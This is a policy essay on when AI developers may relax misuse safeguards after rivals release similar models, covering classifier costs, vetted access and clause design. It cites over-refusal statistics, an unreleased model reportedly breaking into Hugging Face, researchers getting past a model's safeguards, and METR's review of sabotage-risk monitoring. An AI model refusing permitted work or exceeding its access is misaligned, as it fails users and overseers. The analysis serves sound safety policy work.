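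*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that monitoring takes a fifth of OpenAI's computing. That may overstate the share, because the 20% overhead applies only to the computing OpenAI monitors, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much that is. If it monitored a quarter, the overhead would be 5% of the total. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A competitor clause would save none of this money, because a rival's weak biology classifier does not give a developer a reason to stop monitoring its own models for break-ins.

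### Wrongful refusals

Anthropic's first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer system refused 0.05%. Even when the average is this low, a few professions can face many more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the paper on the first version, reports that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set but 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that many came from a poor grasp of chemistry rather than from strict rules.

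Fable 5 was far more cautious. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, as Claburn (2026) reports in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. That figure isn't comparable with 1 in 2,000 requests, since one session can contain dozens of requests and the safeguards were sometimes right to trigger. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that Fable rejected anything that "could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to PoweredByAI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first.

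Biologists had more reason to complain, because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. The August update helped patients, students and doctors more than laboratories. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". So Anthropic can't yet sell the general version of Fable to drug companies for their main work.

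A developer can reduce this cost without becoming much more permissive. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with 844 biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

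Opus 4.8 refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences as Sonnet 5, but it refused toxins only about 6 percentage points less often. A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised a danger, so the figures are weak evidence of how well either model protects against misuse. But they show that two models from one company can refuse toxins at similar rates and still differ greatly in how easy they are to work with.

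### Whether customers leave

The best-documented case of a customer going elsewhere came after OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but leading commercial models blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

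Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but states that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Besides avoiding refusals, running GLM-5.2 privately kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, according to Open Source For You (2026). Commercial models therefore lost one urgent job, but OpenAI could win later ones through trusted access without relaxing safeguards for the public.

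Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, calls this kind of friction a "safety penalty". It suggests, among other things, that users keep the leading cloud models for most tasks and automatically send whatever those models refuse to a less restricted one. The biology platform that Anthropic caught in May had built a similar system. When a customer does this, the leading model's provider at first loses only the refused requests, but the loss could grow because a company that already runs a second model can easily move more work to it.

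None of this shows that customers are leaving in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the quarter after Fable's launch, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to several things, including strong competition from Astra, customers' dislike of recent Opus models, Fable's data retention, and possibly the season. He doesn't list refusals. The data is retained partly for account monitoring, so monitoring may have lost Anthropic more business than its classifiers did. A developer that relaxed its classifiers but kept the monitoring would not win back customers who left over data retention.

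### The cost of delay

Complaints about the cost of safety often combine the cost of running a safeguard on a model already for sale with the revenue a company loses while it holds a model back. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch both and consider whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

Delaying a model's release can cost much more than classifiers do. If a new model raised the revenue of the company in the earlier example by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million, more than eleven times what the 1% classifiers cost in a quarter. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August 2026, when it paused some training while it secured its research systems and gathered evidence about how its models behave. Weaker refusals for customers would not have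 let that training happen sooner.

Strict deployment safeguards can allow an earlier release. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable by "weeks or months". It launched with a crude one instead, accepting that this would frustrate biologists so that everyone else could have the model sooner.

Building safeguards before a launch takes staff time and money. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in the month before Fable's release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. A developer could save some of that effort if it accepted weaker protections before the launch because of a rival's model, for example through OpenAI's review of baseline risk. Relaxing a safeguard after it is finished doesn't recover the time and salaries already spent on it.

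### Reactions to the competitor clauses

Critics attacked OpenAI's clause within a day of its publication in April 2025. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, read the clause as a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governs its decisions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also reports that some experts praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments on safety tests but was glad overall to see an update. Many of the other complaints were about OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk.

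The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to the reasoning. He accepted that a rival's release can change which precautions are worth taking. He welcomed OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any change publicly, but wanted the company to name the rival too. He also suggested that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's protections include everything the rival does and more, because otherwise two companies could each call the other reckless. He objected that another company's recklessness is not a commercial reason to relax precautions. A developer would probably be wise to keep them out of self-interest.

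OpenAI answers the fear of a race by promising, in the clause, to stay more protective than the rival. That condition and the others got little attention. In Goldman and Kahn's summary, OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A company that used such a clause should expect similar headlines, however carefully it had met the conditions.

Anthropic lost trust when it rewrote its safety pledge in February 2026, even though the rewrite lowered no existing protection. GovAI reports that people who had thought the company's earlier promise to pause was binding felt misled. Anthropic had put the exception that applied if rivals were careless in a footnote, and had not corrected the impression that the promise was firm. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* later described the rewrite as Anthropic "weakening its own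 safety pledge".

Anthropic answered that stopping alone would be dangerous, and that its old rules had created a bad incentive. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. GovAI's two researchers were negative at first but came to agree with most of this, and thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow. They still worried that other companies would use the rewritten rules as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

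Staff may be harder to persuade than customers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Coxon did not resign over a competitor clause, but he had joined that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, as The State of AI notes. A company that visibly matched a careless rival would lose some of the reputation that attracts such recruits.

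The wider public is uneasy about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a US poll published in October, 64% said that AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls did not cover whether a company should lower a safeguard because a rival has. A person could want slower development and still be annoyed when a chatbot refuses to answer a question about a virus. The results are better evidence of how politicians and the press would react to relaxed safeguards than of what paying customers would do.

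### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The clearest commercial loss over a safeguard happened to Anthropic, whose safeguards were strong. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, after learning that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's protections. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic then disabled both for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable did not return until July 1.

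Anthropic mainly defended itself by comparing Fable with other models. In one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. The US Commerce Secretary kept the right to bring back the controls, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

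Anthropic had to tighten a safeguard despite the reasoning behind competitor clauses, even when the evidence for that reasoning was good. A developer that had lowered the safeguard on purpose would presumably have found its decision harder to explain.

The order wasn't simply a punishment for weak protection, though. Officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and the government's own testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that orders like this could cost a developer billions in revenue and push foreign customers towards other suppliers.

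The case applies fairly well to other cyber safeguards, where a government can react to a demonstration before anyone is hurt. It is only suggestive for biology. Officials would probably react at least as strongly to a model that helped with a pathogen, but showing that the help works takes longer than running a piece of code.

In response, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. If governments adopt the scale, a developer could more easily defend a safeguard that lets through what rivals' models already offer.

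### Insurance and the limit on a company's losses

Insurance normally gives a company a reason to be careful, because an insurer can charge more for a larger risk. That incentive may not work for catastrophic misuse. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", can cover. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that business customers could delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. It attributes that risk to its dispute with the Pentagon, so the warning is evidence that customers dislike uncertainty about a supplier, but not that they study its classifiers.

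Without insurance, the most a company can lose is roughly what it is worth. Morningstar puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion, based on its latest funding round. In the earlier example, relaxing a safeguard added a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that killed a million people. If such an attack destroyed the company, the expected loss to its shareholders would be just under $10 million a year, while the expected harm to everyone was $100 million a year. A relaxation that earned $50 million a year would therefore look profitable to the company even though the expected harm to the public was twice that amount, so a board can't substitute the commercial result for the estimate of total risk.

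### What a narrow relaxation would save

A developer might stop blocking requests to find software flaws, because GLM-5.2 finds them too, but keep blocking requests to build attacks. This would save almost no computing, because the first screen would still have to read every exchange to catch attack-building and dangerous biology. It would save none if the developer kept the old classifier running silently to detect misuse. The developer would also have to pay for the tests and records needed to justify the change.

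The main commercial gain from relaxing safeguards would be fewer wrongful refusals. Security teams would get answers they now have to seek elsewhere, and the developer would keep work that now goes to open models. But a better classifier or vetted access could recover many of the same customers. Relaxing safeguards would mainly add the customers those measures miss, such as a small company under attack at the weekend with no time to apply for access, or an independent researcher who doesn't qualify.

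Biology probably has fewer such customers. Drug companies and universities do much of the work that Fable now turns away, and a developer can check who they are. Developers mostly don't need business from the novices who would gain most from an open biology model, and those novices are the people the classifiers are meant to stop.

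## Deciding which safeguards may move

A developer does best to choose its rule for relaxing safeguards before a rival's release makes the decision urgent. In the week of the release, its board would have only customer complaints and a few benchmark scores, with no time to collect better evidence. The possible rules keep different things constant: every safeguard, the total risk, the safeguards in certain areas, or the strength of the protection.

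### Four positions

The strictest rule is that no safeguard against catastrophic misuse may be relaxed. A company that follows it never has to estimate how attackers behave, which nobody can yet do well, and can't join a race to the bottom. No large developer seems to have adopted the rule for all areas. Williams and colleagues come close to it when they question using a rival's model as a baseline, although they accept marginal risk as a sensible measure in general. But the company may keep refusing honest people long after the refusals have stopped protecting anyone. For example, it would still block its customers from looking for a certain kind of software flaw even if every free model could find it.

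OpenAI's competitor clause is close to a rule that a company may relax any safeguard as long as total risk doesn't rise. The clause is no stricter for biology than for cyber, and in August 2026 OpenAI said its preparations for Astra followed the same principle it had applied to biology in June 2025. The best argument for this rule is that it limits total risk, which is what matters to potential victims. If the estimate of total risk is right, honest users gain and nobody is in more danger. But the estimate can range from no added risk to a large increase depending on the switching rate, and the company that makes it profits from a low estimate.

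A developer could instead keep its biology and chemistry safeguards fixed and relax only those for cyber. Anthropic's published rules come close to this position, since they protect the biology and chemistry safeguards and don't mention cyber. In practice Anthropic has been stricter, tightening Fable's cyber classifier after Amazon's researchers got past it. The argument for treating cyber differently is that the worst biological attacks are far deadlier, and that blocking ordinary hacking help may stop few attackers. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that criminal groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". But these areas are too broad to decide which safeguards to relax, because an attack on a hospital network can kill people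 and many questions about viruses are harmless.

The remaining position fixes the level of protection and lets the means change. Under Anthropic's commitment on known chemical and biological weapons, the specifics may change, but Anthropic will keep "equally or more robust measures over time". OpenAI set a similar requirement for Astra, whose safeguards must prevent malicious users from building attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems. A developer with this rule can replace a classifier with a more precise one, or a filter with an identity check, without having to argue about rivals.

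The difficulty is measuring protection. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the figure depends on which jailbreaks are in the set. If attackers invented better ones and OpenAI didn't add them, the score could stay at 91.5% while actual protection declined.

A developer could keep a fixed level in biology and chemistry and use a more flexible rule for some cyber tasks, if the areas differ enough to justify it.

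### Biology, chemistry and cyber compared

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst plausible harm | A pandemic | Mass poisoning in one place | Long failures of essential services, huge losses, some deaths |
| Reversibility | None once a pathogen spreads | None for the victims, but the harm stays local | Owners can usually restore systems, but not recover leaked secrets |
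| Speed of defence | Months for a vaccine | Hours, where antidotes are at hand | Days or weeks for a fix, sometimes years for everyone to install it |
| Use of the same request to defenders | Some, mostly in known institutions | Some, mostly in industry | Very high, including for small firms and volunteers |

Anthropic sets its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons at events at least as bad as Covid-19, which has caused more than seven million reported deaths. The best-known chemical attack by a private group, the 1995 release of sarin on the Tokyo subway, killed more than a dozen people, although the cult behind it had money and trained chemists. NotPetya, often called the costliest cyberattack so far, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, well below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

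Past attacks may not show what newer models make possible. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. A developer should therefore not assume that cyber harm will stay at its 2017 level.

The difference in how quickly defenders can respond is better established. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Software makers can act within days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, began fixing them soon after receiving the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). But a fix protects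 only the people who install it, and hospital equipment or factory controls may run for years without an update.

Attackers and defenders also need the same answer more often in cyber. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) argues that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an attack on it. If so, a developer could not sensibly relax a block on finding flaws while keeping one on exploiting them.

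Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate enough abilities for a developer to have different safeguards for each. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and built working attacks for 948 of them, or 55%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, built only 166 working attacks with the same research tools, and GLM-5.2 was also much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. But defenders sometimes need a working attack too, to prove that a flaw is serious. GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox flaws were worse than earlier reports had indicated, which helps Mozilla decide what to repair first.

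In biology, honest users mostly need the knowledge around a dangerous step, such as how a virus causes disease or how a vaccine works. The users who do need help with the step itself usually work in laboratories that a developer can identify, which makes it easier to give them that help without giving it to everyone.

### The defender's window

OpenAI justifies its limits on cyber abilities by arguing that a new model can find flaws that have gone unnoticed for years, and that defenders can repair many of them first if they get the model before attackers have anything equally good. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, calls this period a defender's window and says it gives defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage".

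In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that earlier in 2026 the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that open-weight models have since come within a few months of the frontier. He gives a small example of what defenders can do in that time. When he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his simple personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, then fixed them in about an hour.

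On this argument, a cyber safeguard is valuable because it delays attackers. UK AISI put the delay at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, and security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. So the delay is long enough for at least one round of repairs, though probably too short for a hospital to replace old equipment.

The argument supports letting some cyber safeguards expire. Once open models can do a particular task as well as the developer's own, attackers have that capability, and a small company without vetted access has to defend itself without it. Continuing to refuse that company wastes the time the safeguard gained by delaying attackers.

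Astra's lead over Kimi K3 also counts against relaxing safeguards as soon as a rival gets close. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 32% for Kimi K3. The two testers used different set-ups, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the gap is very large. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. A developer that lowered Astra's safeguards because of Kimi K3 would have given away an advantage that defenders still had.

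Scores can also change quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that results on hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for a newer model in November. A decision about which tasks rivals can match may therefore be wrong within a few months.

Biology has no comparable period after which a safeguard has clearly served its purpose. Six months of early access won't let anyone vaccinate the public against a pathogen that nobody has made yet. It could help companies that sell synthetic DNA improve their screening, or help governments buy protective equipment, but these measures reduce the danger without removing it.

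### Vetted access

Relaxing cyber safeguards is a larger step for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Both companies sell their strongest cyber abilities to approved customers, but Anthropic's public version, Fable, and its vetted version, Mythos, are the same underlying model. Removing Fable's cyber safeguards would therefore give the public roughly what Mythos customers have. OpenAI trained its vetted version, GPT-6 Cyber, further for security work, so lowering the safeguards on its public version, Astra, would still leave the public with a somewhat weaker tool.

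OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for work like investigating break-ins and checking repairs. Daybreak Red opens models trained specifically for security. OpenAI measured how often each version would complete advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws together or getting around a login:

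| Version | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters added only half a percentage point on these requests, because the model still refused. Customers may hardly notice if a developer drops a classifier to please them. The classifier matters more for disguised requests that get past the model's refusals, which honest customers have little reason to send. But the result covers only the most advanced work, and Blue users probably gain more on ordinary tasks.

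OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. Since September 2026 it has also required individual users in the programme to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. None of this stops an approved user who turns out to be malicious, but OpenAI would at least know who it was.

O'Shei objects that large companies can afford this kind of access, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software cannot. The objection is strongest for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI at first limited to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). However, individuals can apply to Daybreak, and volunteers can benefit from the results without joining. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 serious flaws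 in the core of a popular operating system and is working with open-source developers to repair them. Someone still has to check and install those repairs, and it may be the same volunteers.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will still block some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses.

For biology, OpenAI has a special access programme for selected research institutions, and Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its classifiers. Vetters have more evidence to check in biology than in cyber, because a university laboratory has a safety officer, a registered address and a publication record, while an important piece of software may depend on one person working at home.

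But a good institution can employ a dangerous person. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though a later scientific review questioned how firmly the laboratory evidence supported this. Ivins would have passed almost any check on credentials. A developer can limit this danger by approving users for a named project rather than for any request, and by monitoring approved accounts more closely than ordinary ones. It also needs to know who the final user is, since the platform that Anthropic caught in May 2026 was passing on requests from dozens of scientists.

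### Narrower classifiers and warnings about the rival

A developer should try to make a classifier more precise before loosening it, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026. This works when the classifier mistakes harmless questions for dangerous ones. A more precise classifier would still block a vaccine researcher who needs information that others could use to cause harm, so vetted access is the better remedy in that case.

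The developer can also try to change the rival's conduct or limit its effects by reporting its findings to the rival and to a body able to repeat the tests. Independent tests matter because a company complaining about a competitor has an obvious conflict of interest. In the US, that body would probably be CAISI, which has already tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI as the federal government's main institution for the safety of advanced AI. The developer should make these reports privately at first, since a public warning would also tell attackers which model to download.

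A warning is most useful when the rival's model is closed, because the rival can then add the missing protection. If the model is open-weight, hosting companies could still help, because many people can't run a large model themselves and pay a host to do it. OpenAI's October blueprint asks governments to require these companies and AI developers to secure the systems they control. If hosts also put classifiers on dangerous open models, fewer users blocked by the careful developer could easily switch to those models, so its safeguards would prevent more harm. This would not affect skilled groups with their own computers.

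Anthropic also plans to help governments prepare for new types of weapons by identifying the most worrying routes to an attack and advising policymakers on how to detect and respond to one early. This work would also help after a rival's release, because it reduces the harm whichever model an attacker uses.

### A worked case in biology

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model about as capable in biology as a developer's own. The developer's safeguards block 95% of harmful attempts. Its head of product asks to drop the output classifier, arguing that biologists complain about it and that the danger now exists anyway. The numbers in this example are invented.

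The company first checks its own rules. Under a commitment like Anthropic's, it could drop the classifier only by replacing it with something at least as robust. Suppose instead that it has a clause like OpenAI's, so the request can go forward.

The developer's staff then train the rival's model to stop refusing requests and run the same tests that led them to rate their own model as dangerous. The two models score about the same on written questions. In red-teaming, the rival's model is worse at explaining why an experiment has failed, which is where novices often need help. The staff estimate that a malicious user has a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack with the developer's model and a 0.08% chance with the rival's.

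They also switch off the output classifier in a test and find that the refusals and the input classifier still block 75% of attempts. The head of product presents this as a drop from 95% to 75%, but an attacker's chance of getting help rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%.

To estimate total risk, the staff assume 40 malicious users a year. The developer's model now helps 2 of them, and would help 10 without the classifier. The added risk comes from the other 8:

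| Share of blocked users who switch | Chance of success with the rival's model | Added chance of an attack per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.10% | 1 in 250 |
| 80% | 0.10% | 1 in 625 |
| 80% | 0.08% | about 1 in 350 |
| 100% | 0.08% | 1 in 625 |
| 100% | 0.10% | 0 |

The third row is the staff's best guess. It raises the total from these 40 people by about 11%, which would mean nearly 290 expected deaths a year if an attack killed 100,000 people on average.

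The head of product can reasonably reply that the 8 people whom only the output classifier stops have already got past the model's refusals, so they are probably more skilled than average and more likely to get an open model working. Their switching rate could be close to 100%. But people share jailbreaks online, and a beginner can copy one without understanding it. The company can test the reply by looking at the exchanges the classifier has caught. If most of them used copied jailbreaks, the argument that these users are more skilled fails.

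Even with equal models, the added chance is zero only if the switching rate is 100%. At 95%, it is 1 in 2,500 a year, or 40 expected deaths.

The board also has to consider that other developers may copy the company. If two of the same size drop their output classifiers on the same evidence, the three changes together add about three times as much risk as the company's change alone. The company's lawyers point out that California's SB 53 doesn't exclude help that people can get only from another AI model, and that the company's own tests would be evidence in any later lawsuit.

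Dropping the classifier would save about 1% of computing. The main benefit would be fewer wrongful refusals, so the staff count the honest biology requests that only this classifier blocks. Most come from universities and drug companies.

The board should refuse. Vetted access can serve most of the honest users at less risk, and a more precise classifier may serve some of the others. The company should also tell CAISI about the rival's model. The board would have stronger grounds to reconsider if the rival's model proved just as good at correcting failed experiments, if nearly all blocked users demonstrably switched to it, and if no other measure could serve many of the honest users. All three would have to be true at once, and the second is the hardest to show.

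A developer could approve a request to stop blocking searches for software flaws even if it refused a similar request in biology. It would be easier to measure whether a rival's model gives the same help, and small companies without vetted access would benefit. The developer might also detect an increase in attacks within days and restore the block, whereas in biology the first clear sign of a mistake could be an outbreak.

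### Elements of a sound clause

The comparison supports a fixed level of protection for biology, chemistry and the most dangerous cyber tasks, with some room to relax protection for narrower cyber work. A clause setting this out needs six parts. The numbers below are placeholders.

| Element | Draft term | How failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed safeguards | Protection against biological and chemical weapons, and against attacks on hospitals, power and water, stays at its present level or higher | A new product or a reworded policy leaves out something on the list |
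| Absolute floor | In every area, skilled outside testers with 200 hours get full help on no more than 1 in 10 dangerous tasks | Testers exceed the limit, or the company changes the test when it changes the safeguard |
| Evidence | A written case includes the company's own threshold tests on the rival's model, several switching rates and a forecast of misuse | The case relies on one public benchmark, or misuse exceeds the forecast |
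| Outside review | An independent reviewer sees the full case before the change and publishes an opinion | The opinion arrives afterwards, or the company redacts the main evidence |
| End date | The relaxation ends after 90 days, or earlier if the company releases a stronger model | The company renews it with old test results |
| Route back | The old classifier keeps running silently and can block again within a day | A drill takes longer, or a trigger passes and nobody acts |

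The list of fixed safeguards should name harmful tasks rather than particular tools. A company that promised to keep "the output classifier" could not replace it with something better, but could keep the promise with a classifier that hardly worked. The list should also include cyber tasks. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability covers attacks on well-defended critical systems, and harm on that scale may be as hard to undo as the harm from a chemical attack.

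Under OpenAI's clause, a company could lower its safeguards to just above a careless rival's level. A floor closes that gap. Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry suggests that the floor should keep individuals and small teams from becoming "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model. Because that standard describes results, people can argue for years about whether it has been met. A test with a fixed number of hours is cruder, but a failure is clear. The company should use both, and measure total risk against a fixed year so that a series of small steps can't lower the standard.

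The company could model its written case on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wants them before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, but admits that matching the rigor of those older industries is still an aspiration. Safety cases suit a competitor clause better than a training decision in one respect, because whether to lower a single safeguard is a much narrower question than whether a new model is safe to train.

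A written forecast lets the company test its assumptions and makes a bad result harder to explain away. Suppose the company predicts that dangerous requests will rise by no more than a fifth after the change. If they double, it has learned that people who had given up or never tried are now asking, and that the switching rate it assumed was too high.

An end date forces the developer to compare its model with the rival's again before renewing a relaxation. Rivals' models usually improve, which can make renewal easier to justify, but the developer's models improve too. A relaxation that added little risk on one model could add a great deal on its successor, if the successor is well ahead of the rival's model. The developer can also check whether the rival has restored its safeguards, in which case the original reason for the relaxation no longer applies.

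A company can rehearse switching a classifier back on, but it can't take back the answers its model gave while the classifier was off. Some answers about cyberattacks lose their value when software makers fix the flaws involved. Instructions for making a pathogen would stay useful for years, which is the strongest reason to keep biological safeguards on the list of those that may not be relaxed.

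### Whether outsiders can check the decision

Anthropic's rules for reviewing its Risk Reports are a useful model for choosing a reviewer. The reviewer must know how tests of dangerous abilities can give misleading results, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer sees the report with almost nothing blacked out, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

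The rules on when a review must happen are weaker. Anthropic must arrange a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A decision to rely on rivals' models doesn't trigger a review by itself. The reviewer can also receive the report up to a week after the Board and the Trust do, so the Board and the Trust could approve it before any outsider has commented. Anthropic commissions a separate check of its compliance about once a year, but that check covers procedure, not whether the company judged the risk correctly.

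METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reporting on the risk that Anthropic's models could commit sabotage. Sabotage is a different danger from misuse by customers, but the review shows that a developer can let outsiders examine its reasoning about risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A board member or regulator who had read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers the full evidence on any proposal to relax a safeguard.

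Parts of a decision to relax safeguards would be fairly easy to check. Any competent tester can attack the developer's product and see whether its safeguards stay above the floor. CAISI and UK AISI can run an open-weight rival, so an outside reviewer could judge fairly well whether the rival offers the same help with weaker protection.

The switching rate would be much harder to measure, because a reviewer inside one company sees only that company's users. Until somebody can track blocked users across services, a reviewer should ask whether the decision would still be acceptable if few of them switched, and advise against the change if it would not.
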